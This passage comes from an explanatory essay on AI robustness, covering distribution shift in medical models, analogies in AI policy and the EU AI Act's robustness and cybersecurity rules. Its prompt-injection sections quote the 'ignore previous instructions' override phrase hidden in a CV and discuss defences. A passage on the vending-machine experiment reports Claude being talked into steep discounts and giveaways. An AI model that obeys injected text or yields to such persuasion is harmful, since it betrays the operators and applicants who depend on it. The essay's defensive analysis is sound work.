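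Wong, Currey and colleagues give two reasons to think the first possibility had little effect. Recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. The Boston hospitals avoided the problem by running the model silently, so it produced scores that no clinician could read. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a silent period whenever a hospital introduces a model to a new setting.

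CSET describes a larger feedback loop in an article for policymakers from the COVID-19 pandemic. A widely used model of COVID-19 deaths repeatedly failed to match events. CSET explains that policies kept changing both what the model was predicting (how many people fell ill) and the data that went into it (how many people got tested and who they were). Where officials acted on the forecasts, their actions helped change the outcomes being forecast. A prediction of many deaths may lead to restrictions that prevent them, which makes the prediction look wrong. The models that worked were mostly those that predicted only five days ahead.

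Non-specialists most easily overlook distribution shift caused by feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, because it can happen without any outside change. The EU AI Act includes a specific duty on feedback loops for high-risk systems that keep learning while in use.

### A false report and some rules of thumb

CSET gives an example from the stock market. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. US share values fell by $136 billion and recovered three minutes later. CSET partly blames analytics programs, a forerunner of machine learning, that rated the message as reliable and so led people to trade on it. The programs apparently didn't take into account that other reliable sources weren't reporting any explosion.

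This was a changed relation, one of the four changes. Messages from that account had nearly always been true, but this one was false. The story works well with legislators because the cause is obvious and the damage can be measured in money. It is weak evidence, though, because CSET concedes that the full story is unknown, and nobody has shown how much of the fall came from software and how much from frightened traders.

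CSET draws three rules of thumb from cases like this one. Machine learning is more likely to fail where someone has a motive to subvert it or where a relationship that people take for granted suddenly stops holding. It is more likely to succeed where new data continually update the model and no single decision carries high stakes.

The first two rules fit the Associated Press case, which involved both hackers and a sudden change. The second also fits the sepsis alerts of April 2020, although no one was attacking the hospital. None of the rules would have helped anyone predict the poor results of 2018 and 2019, which occurred without an attacker or a sudden change and were partly due to how sepsis was defined.

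The third rule needs the most care. A sepsis model receives new measurements every 15 minutes, but it can't learn from them until somebody establishes which patients had sepsis. Google Flu Trends, another of CSET's examples, failed despite a steady supply of data. It estimated flu from people's searches, and by 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two. Google dropped it in 2015 after several failed repairs. CSET suspects that people's search habits had changed, partly because Google had changed its own product. Finlayson and colleagues add that the model relied too heavily on the season and completely missed the H1N1 flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual seasonal pattern.

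The rules are still a sensible way to decide which proposals to question closely first, but they are too coarse to justify approving a system. If a legislator made "adversarial" or "high-stakes" the trigger for testing in a bill, at least one of those two triggers would leave a system like the first sepsis model untested.

### How medicine translated the idea

Finlayson and colleagues published their guide as a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The guide leaves out the notation and groups shifts by changes that hospital staff can notice in technology, in the population and setting, and in behaviour. It lists 14 plain questions under these headings, such as whether the hospital has new scanners, whether it has new treatments, and whether the AI system has changed how people work. For each question, it lists what clinicians should report and what the hospital's AI committee should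 monitor, and suggests a remedy.

This translation works well because a nurse who cannot estimate P(Y given X) can still report that the laboratory has a new test. It also catches changes that a medical description would miss. In an example from the supplement, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, after changes to US billing codes and payment groups, while reported deaths among these patients fell. The rise was probably due more to changes in what hospitals recorded than to changes in their patients.

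The guide defines dataset shift more narrowly than most researchers do. Finlayson and colleagues use the term when a system underperforms because its development data don't match the data it handles in use. Under the wider definition, the mismatch is a shift whether or not performance falls. The difference would matter in a contract that requires a vendor to report "any dataset shift", because under the narrower definition the vendor could wait until patients were already getting worse predictions.

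In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, observed that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked manufacturers, hospitals and others what they measure once a device is in use, what triggers a closer look, and how users' habits affect performance over time. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The document states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so it sets no requirements.

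The FDA treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same broad set of changes, though researchers often use "concept drift" only for a change in the relation between input and outcome. The broad usage suits a regulator's reporting rules, because a duty to report falling performance shouldn't wait for a diagnosis of the cause, but choosing a remedy does require one.

Monitoring for distribution shift is also harder than it sounds. A hospital can watch a model's inputs and outputs automatically, and *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* found effective tools for this in simulations with images of the retina. The paper recommends testing them on shifts that a deployed system has actually met before anyone relies on the tools. But watching the inputs may not reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.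 For example, scans of COVID-19 patients might look much the same after vaccination, while far fewer of the patients die. To detect that change, someone has to compare predictions with what happened, which means paying people to label new cases at regular intervals, as *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes.

### Drift, borders and retraining

"Drift" suggests slow change, and some writers use it that way. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* defines data drift as gradual change and contrasts it with data shift. The effect of statins was gradual, but the switch of hospital software was sudden, and the market fell and recovered within minutes. A regulator who hears "drift" may think an annual review is enough, so it helps to say "change" and say how fast it happens.

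Researchers call inputs unlike the training data "out of distribution", but a distribution doesn't always have a clear border that a case can be seen to cross. Engineers can set limits on where a machine may operate, but the distribution doesn't supply them. There is something like a border when a diagnosis is missing from the training data. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recounts a contest in which the best skin-image program fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on more realistic cases, and had particular trouble with such diagnoses. A program may still give a confident answer to an image it cannot recognise. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe useful software that tries to detect out-of-distribution inputs and set the model's predictions aside. But suppose a program trained on patients at a specialist clinic is used at a general practice, and only the frequency of the disease differs. Checking patients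 one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each of them could equally have gone to the specialist clinic.

Finlayson and colleagues list retraining among the suggested remedies for all 14 questions in their guide, but it takes work and time. Somebody has to collect new cases and establish the correct answers, which may take months for a disease. Until then, the hospital has to choose between a model it no longer trusts and no model. The old model may also have influenced the records collected after the change, as when its alerts prompted the orders that later count as sepsis. Once the model is retrained, the old test results no longer apply to it. Sometimes a new threshold is enough, and sometimes it is sensible to switch the model off, as at Michigan in 2020.

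A better model also helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first, according to Epic figures reported by Wong, Currey and colleagues.

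## Which analogies help, and which mislead?

Analogies can do more harm than a misleading word such as "drift", because people who compare a new problem to a familiar one tend to borrow the familiar solution too.

Loose analogies are less risky for researchers, who can check them against the code and the mathematics, than for lawyers, who rely on analogies much more. A court deals with a new case partly by asking which earlier cases it resembles, and *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls analogy and metaphor central to legal rhetoric. The choice of comparison can settle which rules apply. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how this happens in AI policy. Policymakers who think of AI as a product want safety checks before sale, those who think of it as a platform want rules on content and personal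 data, and those who think of it as critical infrastructure want testing and certification like that for aircraft or nuclear plants. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this an "analogy trap", though they concede that institutions normally learn this way and often succeed. They propose instead to treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society beside people, states and enterprises, which is another analogy and needs the same scrutiny.

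Security engineers reuse remedies for a similar reason. Many new attacks resemble old ones, so an engineer who recognises the type usually knows the fix.

*Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024) examines what feelings each metaphor for ChatGPT evokes, where it helps people understand AI, and how it portrays the relationship between humans and AI. For someone who has to make a decision, it is more practical to ask what an analogy implies about the cause of the failure, the remedy, and who is responsible. They then have to check each answer against how the system works, because an analogy can be right about the cause and wrong about the remedy.

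### A database and a CV

Prompt injection shows how much the choice of analogy can matter. Many security professionals compare it with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases.

SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a customer types a surname into a website, and the website inserts whatever was typed into an SQL command that finds that person's record. An attacker types a surname followed by more SQL, which retrieves everybody else's records as well. The database receives all of this as one command and runs it.

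Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the customer's text separately. The text can't change the command, so the database just searches for it as a surname, even if an attacker wrote it as SQL.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of recruitment software that sends a language model a candidate's CV with instructions to score whether it meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model does so, untrusted data has worked as an instruction, as in SQL injection.

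David C nevertheless calls the comparison dangerous, because a language model has nothing like the blank in a parameterised query. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritise real instructions, or try to detect suspicious text. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but the underlying technology still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. His forecast could be wrong, but buyers have to plan for the systems on sale now.

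| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A program mixes a stranger's text into a command | A program mixes a stranger's text into a prompt, and the model has no firm boundary between the two |
| Remedy | Parameterised queries, which remove the flaw | Limits on what the system can do, which reduce the damage |
| Responsibility | Mainly the developer who left out a standard fix | Also whoever chose to give a model that task and those powers |

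The analogy is roughly right about the cause but wrong about the remedy, and that error also misleads people about responsibility. A buyer who believes the analogy will ask whether the vendor has fixed prompt injection, and may accept a yes. David C advises being suspicious of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" these attacks. For instance, a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" does little, because an attacker can reword the request in endless ways.

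The history of SQL injection is still a useful warning. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears a similar wave of break-ins as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

### The confusable deputy

David C proposes another comparison from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing powers the attacker lacks. A caretaker with keys to every office makes the same kind of mistake when he lets in a stranger carrying a forged note. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks nobody can remove the risk from the model itself.

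This leads to better decisions because the designer asks what an attacker could do with the model's powers, as well as how to keep bad text out. David C wants ordinary software, which behaves predictably, to limit what the model can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A recruiter wouldn't let a candidate open other candidates' files or send email from the company's account, so the model shouldn't be able to do either while it is reading a CV. The company should also log what the system does, since attackers probably need several attempts. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, perhaps it shouldn't use a language model for the job.

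The new analogy is also flawed, partly because it directs attention to stolen powers, which the candidate in the example may not need. The model's ordinary task is to score CVs, and a hidden sentence in a CV can raise its score even if the model has no access to files or email. The recruiter needs another safeguard against this, such as having a person read the CVs that the model approves.

A deputy can also learn from being fooled. The recruiter can add a warning to the model's instructions, which may help a little, but the model's parameters do not change between one CV and the next, so a trick that worked on Monday may work again on Tuesday. People can blame a caretaker for neglecting their duties, and even dismiss them, but a model has no duties. The analogy is a good guide to design, but anyone assigning responsibility should look at who gave the model its access.

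### Words that lawyers and computer scientists share

People outside a field sometimes take its metaphorical technical terms literally. Cooper and colleagues report that some misunderstandings at the 2023 Generative AI and Law workshop, which focused on US law, took many false starts to clear up. Technologists use "pre-training" for the early, general-purpose phase of training, but the legal scholars assumed it meant preparing the data beforehand. Many technologists didn't know that "harm" has a specific meaning in law.

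"Memorization" caused a subtler problem. In machine learning, it means that a model encodes details of its training data and can produce outputs that closely resemble them. Researchers can measure this precisely, but outsiders also use the word for things those measurements don't capture, such as an image model imitating an artist's style. The word also suggests a deliberate act, like an actor learning a script, but developers don't treat the examples a model memorizes any differently from the rest. A lawyer looking for the decision to have a model memorize a particular book may find that nobody made one, even if the model can reproduce pages of it.

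The workshop discussed other metaphors that mislead. Comparing a language model to a search engine wrongly suggests that the remedy for an unlawful text is to delete it from the database. A model doesn't look anything up in its training data when it answers, so deleting the original file leaves the model unchanged. Cooper and colleagues also point out that nobody selects and arranges pieces when a model generates an image. Calling the image a collage implies that somebody did, and selection and arrangement matter in US copyright law.

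"Training" brings to mind a dog that earns treats. The comparison is partly right, because training adjusts a model to score better on a measure of success. But a dog usually moves from easy tricks to harder ones, while developers typically score a model with the same formula throughout, with no such progression. Cooper and colleagues think that even a flawed metaphor is useful to people who know where it breaks down, and the workshop did not conclude that people should give up metaphors.

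### Human-like language in policy documents

Many policy documents define AI by comparing it with people. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, examined 40 documents on AI policy and ethics that governments, companies and other organisations published between 2017 and 2019. They found that 57% of the definitions in these documents compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. By contrast, when Krafft and colleagues asked 86 AI researchers to choose the best of four sample definitions, 65% picked one based on how well a system reasons or does its task, with no comparison to humans.

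The choice matters because some systems that fail in the ways described so far do not seem humanlike. An automated licence plate reader can misread an altered or unfamiliar plate, like any other image model, but a rule about machines that imitate human thought might not cover it. In a related survey, 80% of researchers agreed that these readers are AI, but earlier interviews had found city employees who did not think so.

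These documents are old, and not all of them came from lawmakers. Formal definitions of AI have since moved closer to those researchers prefer. Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That definition describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the EU AI Act now uses similar wording.

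Human-like language has returned with AI agents, systems that carry out several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven frameworks that apply to agents. The government of New South Wales in Australia, for example, writes that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously" and have a memory that helps them improve. According to Osmond and Jego, the model's parameters in a typical agent stay fixed after release. The agent's apparent memory is software that saves text and puts it back into a later prompt. They worry that a regulator who believes the agent learns will demand new certificates as it "evolves", and will neglect the developer's decisions about what data it can reach. They suggest that drafters use such words partly because they have no other vocabulary readily available, and partly because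 AI companies use them.

Their main point holds up well under the test. If an agent finds a new use for personal data, a regulator who pictures a wayward employee will examine the agent's judgment, when it would be more useful to ask who gave it access to the data. But Osmond and Jego overstate the case when they claim that an agent's behaviour is strictly bounded by its tool permissions, the surrounding code and the system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions. Permissions and code can set firm limits, but a system prompt can't, which is why the hidden sentence in the CV works. An AI system can also behave differently once its store of saved notes has grown, even if the model is unchanged, so a regulator could have good reason to test it again. The eleven frameworks include a bank's press release and an academic working paper, so they are uneven evidence about the law.

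### Tricked, illusion, bug and patch

The same test works on the everyday words that people use for adversarial examples and related failures.

"The model was tricked" correctly implies that someone went looking for the error. But it also implies that the model held a belief and that a more alert model would have noticed something odd, so the remedy seems to be making the model more suspicious. It places responsibility on the trickster, as in a fraud, and makes the company that gave strangers access to the model look like a fellow victim. A safer description is that someone found an input that the model gets wrong. "Tricked" is false for distribution shift, since nobody tricked the sepsis alarm when COVID-19 arrived.

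Comparing adversarial examples with optical illusions helps to show that a generally reliable visual system can fail systematically on a specially designed picture. A picture that fools one person also fools most others, much as an attack on one model often works on another. But the comparison misleads in two ways. It suggests that the model is seeing something that isn't there, whereas the tiny alterations in the experiment with relabelled cats and dogs were real clues that people can't see. It also makes the problem seem harmless, because illusions are mostly a curiosity and nobody is to blame for them. An attacker, however, can design an altered image for a particular product and purpose.

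A "bug" is normally a mistake in a program that somebody can find and correct. An image model that fails on an adversarial example may contain no such mistake. Training can work as intended and still produce a model that is accurate on ordinary images but fragile on others. The word fits some failures elsewhere in the AI system, such as the altered data feed that disrupted the intensive care model.

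"Patch" needs the most caution, because it implies that the problem can be fixed. A software patch usually changes a small part of a program and closes a known hole. Retraining a model on known attacks may leave it open to new ones and can change its answers to ordinary inputs. The software around the model is easier to patch. In an afternoon, a developer can remove a CV-reading system's ability to send email, and no wording in a CV can restore it. When a vendor reports a patch, the buyer should ask which part changed and what attacks the vendor has tried since.

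### The case for human-like language

Describing software in human terms can still be useful. Such language is short and needs no introduction, and it can help people predict what a system will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) sets out the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which holds that the most effective way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals, whatever is going on inside.

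A recruiter who thinks "This program tries to do whatever the text tells it to" will expect trouble from an instruction hidden in a CV. It is more accurate to say that the program predicts the next token, but that description gives her no obvious reason to worry about CVs. The NCSC's preferred analogy also compares the program to a person, which is partly why it works better than the comparison with a database.

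Comparing a model to a person gives wrong predictions when the two would react differently. A human clerk who found the instruction hidden in the CV would probably conclude that the candidate was cheating, rather than follow it. A radiologist would not change a diagnosis because every pixel had moved by one shade of grey, though a model might. Freire and colleagues recommend separating what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it. A lawyer can reasonably write that the model "followed" the instruction in the CV, but should not infer that it understood the instruction or could have chosen to refuse it. Finding a remedy still requires someone to describe the mechanism.

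### Whether metaphors change opinions

Many critics of human-like language assume that it changes what people think about AI. Experiments give this only limited support.

The best-known evidence that metaphors can affect policy preferences is about crime. People who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city were more inclined to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who read about it as a "beast" (recounted in Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *From tools to thieves*). Cheng and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from the US public. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the differences in people's trust in it. This is a correlation, and the causation may run the other way, since someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

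*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like language changes people's views of it. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of realistic articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited the articles to use human-like language or avoid it, while keeping the content the same. For example, one version mentioned how models "think", where the other mentioned the mechanisms behind them. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The researchers used a statistical method that can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and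 was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so a single reading session can change some opinions. The change in confidence is less certain than the other result, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. Hou and colleagues also caution that they studied one session with US participants, and that years of exposure might have a larger effect.

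Responsibility might be the exception. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants gave an AI more responsibility when the text described it as an artist than when the text described it as a human artist's tool. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous medical advice had put people in hospital. One version said the program "made an error"; the other said it generated a bad recommendation and made the company more prominent. Students with little experience of AI blamed the program more in the first version, but the average blame across all students was almost the same in both, at 50 and 49 out of 100. After accounting for experience, the analysis found that students blamed the company less in the first version, although the simple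 average was slightly higher there (72 against 69). These results are weak evidence for claims about courts or juries.

Blaming the AI also doesn't necessarily excuse its developers. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants still held developers causally responsible when they saw the AI as a leading cause. Trust, too, seems hard to change through wording alone. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) found that human-like wording appeared to matter more when combined with certain types of product than by itself.

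A comparison can still do harm without changing anyone's general opinion of AI. The SQL analogy can mislead people about which remedy to choose, but Hou and colleagues and Petersen and Almor measured attitudes and blame and did not ask anyone to choose a remedy. The only evidence for this effect is informal and comes from David C, who noticed the mistake while talking to other security professionals, many of them experienced in protecting web applications.

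## Does robustness in European law mean what researchers mean by it?

Lawyers and researchers can mean different things by "robustness", which is now a legal requirement under the European Union's 2024 AI Act. A researcher would call an image model robust if it withstands deliberately altered images. Article 15 of the Act treats that ability as cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for the ability to cope with accidental problems.

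### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices, machinery and toys. Others are high-risk because they are used in an area listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or law enforcement. A program that reads chest X-rays would normally belong to the first group, and software that scores job applicants belongs to the second.

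The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, is responsible for meeting the requirements. The system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. In the instructions, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

The Act's robustness requirement is that the system be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Its cybersecurity requirement is that the system withstand outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Under this requirement, the Act names several attacks from the research literature, including adversarial examples and data poisoning,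 in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

Article 15 contains no test or pass mark. EU product laws usually set general requirements and leave technical bodies to work out the details in standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and they accepted in May 2023. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission approves it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers don't have to use harmonised standards, but those that don't must demonstrate compliance themselves.

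*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) div­ides the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements, which four AI specialists classified. Only a minority directly addressed risks specific to AI, while most called for a process or a document. A provider can therefore do much of its compliance work without deciding what robustness means. To comply with Article 15, however, it must decide, and without a harmonised standard it has little guidance beyond the Act's wording.

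### Accidents and attacks

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to the terms researchers use. The robustness requirement covers unintentional causes of failure, so it corresponds to what researchers call natural robustness. Adversarial robustness falls under the cybersecurity requirement, which covers deliberate attacks.

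| What goes wrong | Research term for what the system lacks | Requirement in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital buys new scanners, and the X-ray program starts to miss patients | Natural robustness | Robustness, Article 15(4) |
| Someone alters an X-ray file so that the program misses a disease | Adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
| A job applicant hides an instruction in a CV | Resistance to prompt injection | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
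| A thief copies the model's parameters | Security, which some researchers include in adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |

Nolte and colleagues present this as an aid to explanation, since both legal terms can cover other things. Cybersecurity, for instance, also includes protection against unauthorised access and against attacks that make a system unavailable.

Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its program "meets the robustness requirement of the AI Act". The hospital's lawyer can expect evidence about new scanners and different patients, but shouldn't assume that anyone has tested the program against altered images. An engineer can make the opposite mistake by submitting excellent results on altered images as proof of robustness. Those results help show compliance with Article 15(5), but not with Article 15(4).

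Intention is an awkward way to separate robustness from cybersecurity, because the same input can arrive by accident or by design. A security specialist's CV might honestly list a talk called "Ignore Previous Instructions and Hire Me", and recruitment software might treat the title as an instruction. Nobody attacked the system, so this would be a failure of robustness. If another applicant hid the same words in white text, it would be a failure of cybersecurity, although the developer needs much the same defences in both cases.

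AI agents make it even harder to separate accidents from attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees got steep discounts just by prompting it. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. These were not accidents, because the customers acted deliberately. But the customers were ordinary users making requests, so they hardly fit the Act's description of attackers as "unauthorised third parties". A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but people could try the same persuasion on an agent that screens job applicants.

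### Where the split came from

European policymakers originally used "robustness" much as researchers do. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines included resilience to attack under the principle of "technical robustness and safety" and, according to Nolte and colleagues, did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI still listed resilience to attacks under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was the first official document to separate the terms, and it moved resilience against attacks to cybersecurity.

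The older meaning survives in Recital 27 of the final Act. Recitals are numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its reasons. They are not strictly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them a lot of weight. Recital 27 refers to the 2019 guidelines and says technical robustness includes resilience "against attempts to alter the use or performance of the AI system". That describes adversarial robustness, which Article 15 puts under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues think the passage is a remnant of drafting.

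Using Recital 27 to explain the robustness requirement therefore brings attacks back into it. Article 15 itself is a safer guide because it is binding. Recital 75 fits Article 15 better than Recital 27 does, since its examples are errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations. However, Recital 75 also uses "technical robustness", while Article 15 uses only "robustness". The difference may be another leftover, or it may mean that robustness in Article 15 also includes organisational measures, such as staff procedures.

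### When a different meaning is not a mistake

Lawyers interpret the terms of EU law autonomously, which means they work out what a word means from the law's own wording, context and purpose. The legal meaning of robustness doesn't have to match the technical one, even if researchers feel that the Act gets the term wrong. Nolte and colleagues follow this principle in their analysis.

On this view, the split between accidents and attacks is a legitimate choice. It also has practical advantages, since testing a program at a second hospital and hiring people to attack it require different skills. The law can use "robustness" more narrowly than researchers do as long as its readers know about the difference.

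The principle is less helpful when the law gives a word two meanings or none, as with "cybersecurity". The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines it as the activities needed to protect networks, information systems and people from cyberthreats. A cyberthreat can be any event that might damage or disrupt a system, whether or not anyone intended it. The AI Act puts accidents under robustness instead. Yet under the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate covers that requirement.

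A provider could thus hold a cybersecurity certificate that covers accidental failures, which the AI Act treats as a matter of robustness. The presumption of conformity applies only to the Act's cybersecurity requirements, so the provider can't safely use the certificate to show that it has dealt with those failures. A regulator should ask which threats the certificate covers and match each one to a paragraph of Article 15.

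### Systems in law, models in research

The AI Act regulates AI systems, while most research on robustness tests models. The chest X-ray program's model ranked patients almost as well at Stanford as at NIH, but at Stanford the system flagged hardly any oedema because its thresholds were wrong for the new hospital. A good research result for the model would not have shown that the system met Article 15. Conversely, a fragile model might be acceptable in a system that detects the model's failures and passes those cases to a person, because the Act lets providers achieve robustness through backup plans.

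Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring developers to assess each component separately, then combine the results to judge the whole system. They point to the cybersecurity paragraph, which lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model as possible targets. The reading is sensible, but good results for every component don't guarantee a good system. The X-ray program failed at Stanford because its model and thresholds no longer matched, so someone has to test the complete system where people will use it.

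Testing is harder when one company makes the model and another makes the system. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), academic researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to examine recruitment software built on a third-party language model. The company that builds the recruitment system is legally responsible for it, but without information that only the model's developer has, it may struggle to show that it complies with the law.

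A 2026 amendment to the Act helps in one such situation. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a company that adapts an existing AI system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, and the original provider then has to cooperate, including by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, so a company should check for such a clause before it starts building.

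### Accuracy as a goal and a measurement

Researchers usually use "accuracy" to mean the share of answers that are right. The Act doesn't define the word, but it requires providers to declare "the relevant accuracy metrics". Nolte and colleagues conclude that accuracy in the Act is a general goal of good performance, which a provider can measure in more than one way. The provider's technical documentation must cover accuracy overall and for the specific groups of people the system is meant to be used on.

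The choice of metric also affects how robust a system appears, because researchers often measure robustness by how far an accuracy score drops when conditions change. A provider that chooses its own metric can pick one that barely drops, as the X-ray program's ranking score did at Stanford. Nolte and colleagues warn of this kind of "robustness hacking" and want standards or guidelines to explain how providers should choose metrics.

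Some tasks have no right answer to measure against. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Its provider must still declare a level of accuracy, but any figure would depend on somebody's view of how much weight each of the three should get.

The Act doesn't define "consistently" either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean that a score such as accuracy varies little over time. By that definition, a consistent system can still perform badly, as a robust one can. Some variation is unavoidable, and the Act doesn't specify how much is too much.

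### How much is enough

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in paragraph 1, but paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". A provider could read the first phrase as permission to stop at a reasonable level, and a regulator could read the second as a demand for the best anyone can achieve.

Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by reading paragraph 4 as explaining what "appropriate" means for robustness. On this reading, the Act still doesn't require perfection. Other articles take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, let providers balance one requirement against another, and allow acceptable risk to remain. Because the state of the art changes, providers have to revisit their decisions from time to time.

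For cybersecurity, the Act requires a system only to be "resilient", not "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues infer that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, perhaps because providers have more control over accidents. That explanation is only partly convincing, because some accidental failures have causes that no provider could control, such as the arrival of COVID-19, and companies have some control over their exposure to attacks. For example, a recruitment company can decide whether a model that reads strangers' CVs should also be able to send email.

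Another difference is that the Act requires both technical and organisational measures for robustness, but its cybersecurity paragraph mentions only technical solutions. The omission is odd because having a person check the CVs that a model approves is an organisational measure, and it may stop a hidden instruction that a filter misses. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must take organisational measures against attacks. Organisations that use a high-risk system do have to take both kinds of measure to make sure they use it according to its instructions.

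The Act's duty on feedback loops is also narrower than the research concept, because it covers only systems that keep learning while in use. A sepsis alert, for example, can affect its own later inputs even if the model's parameters never change. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider of such a system may still have to act, because a feedback loop can make the system less accurate and so put it in breach of paragraph 1.

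### "Model flaws"

The Act lists "model flaws" among the weaknesses and attacks that providers must address, but researchers have no established concept that matches the phrase. In ordinary software, a flaw is often a bug, but many attacks on models don't depend on a bug.

The consequences depend on which meaning of "flaw" a court or regulator adopts. If a flaw is a programming mistake, a provider could truthfully report that its model has none, even if adversarial examples fool it easily. If a flaw is anything an attacker can exploit, practically every model has some, and the provider can only try to limit the damage. Nolte and colleagues favour something close to the second meaning, defining a model flaw as one that lets someone exploit a vulnerability specific to AI.

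They also propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining the model replaced with rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI. A hidden instruction in a CV is an example, since a program that counts years of experience by fixed rules would not follow it. Filling a CV with invisible keywords would also work on a simple keyword counter, so the provider still has to deal with it, but as an ordinary system vulnerability.

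### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the Act. The cybersecurity duty in that part applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could have a significant impact on areas such as public health, security or the market. The Act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

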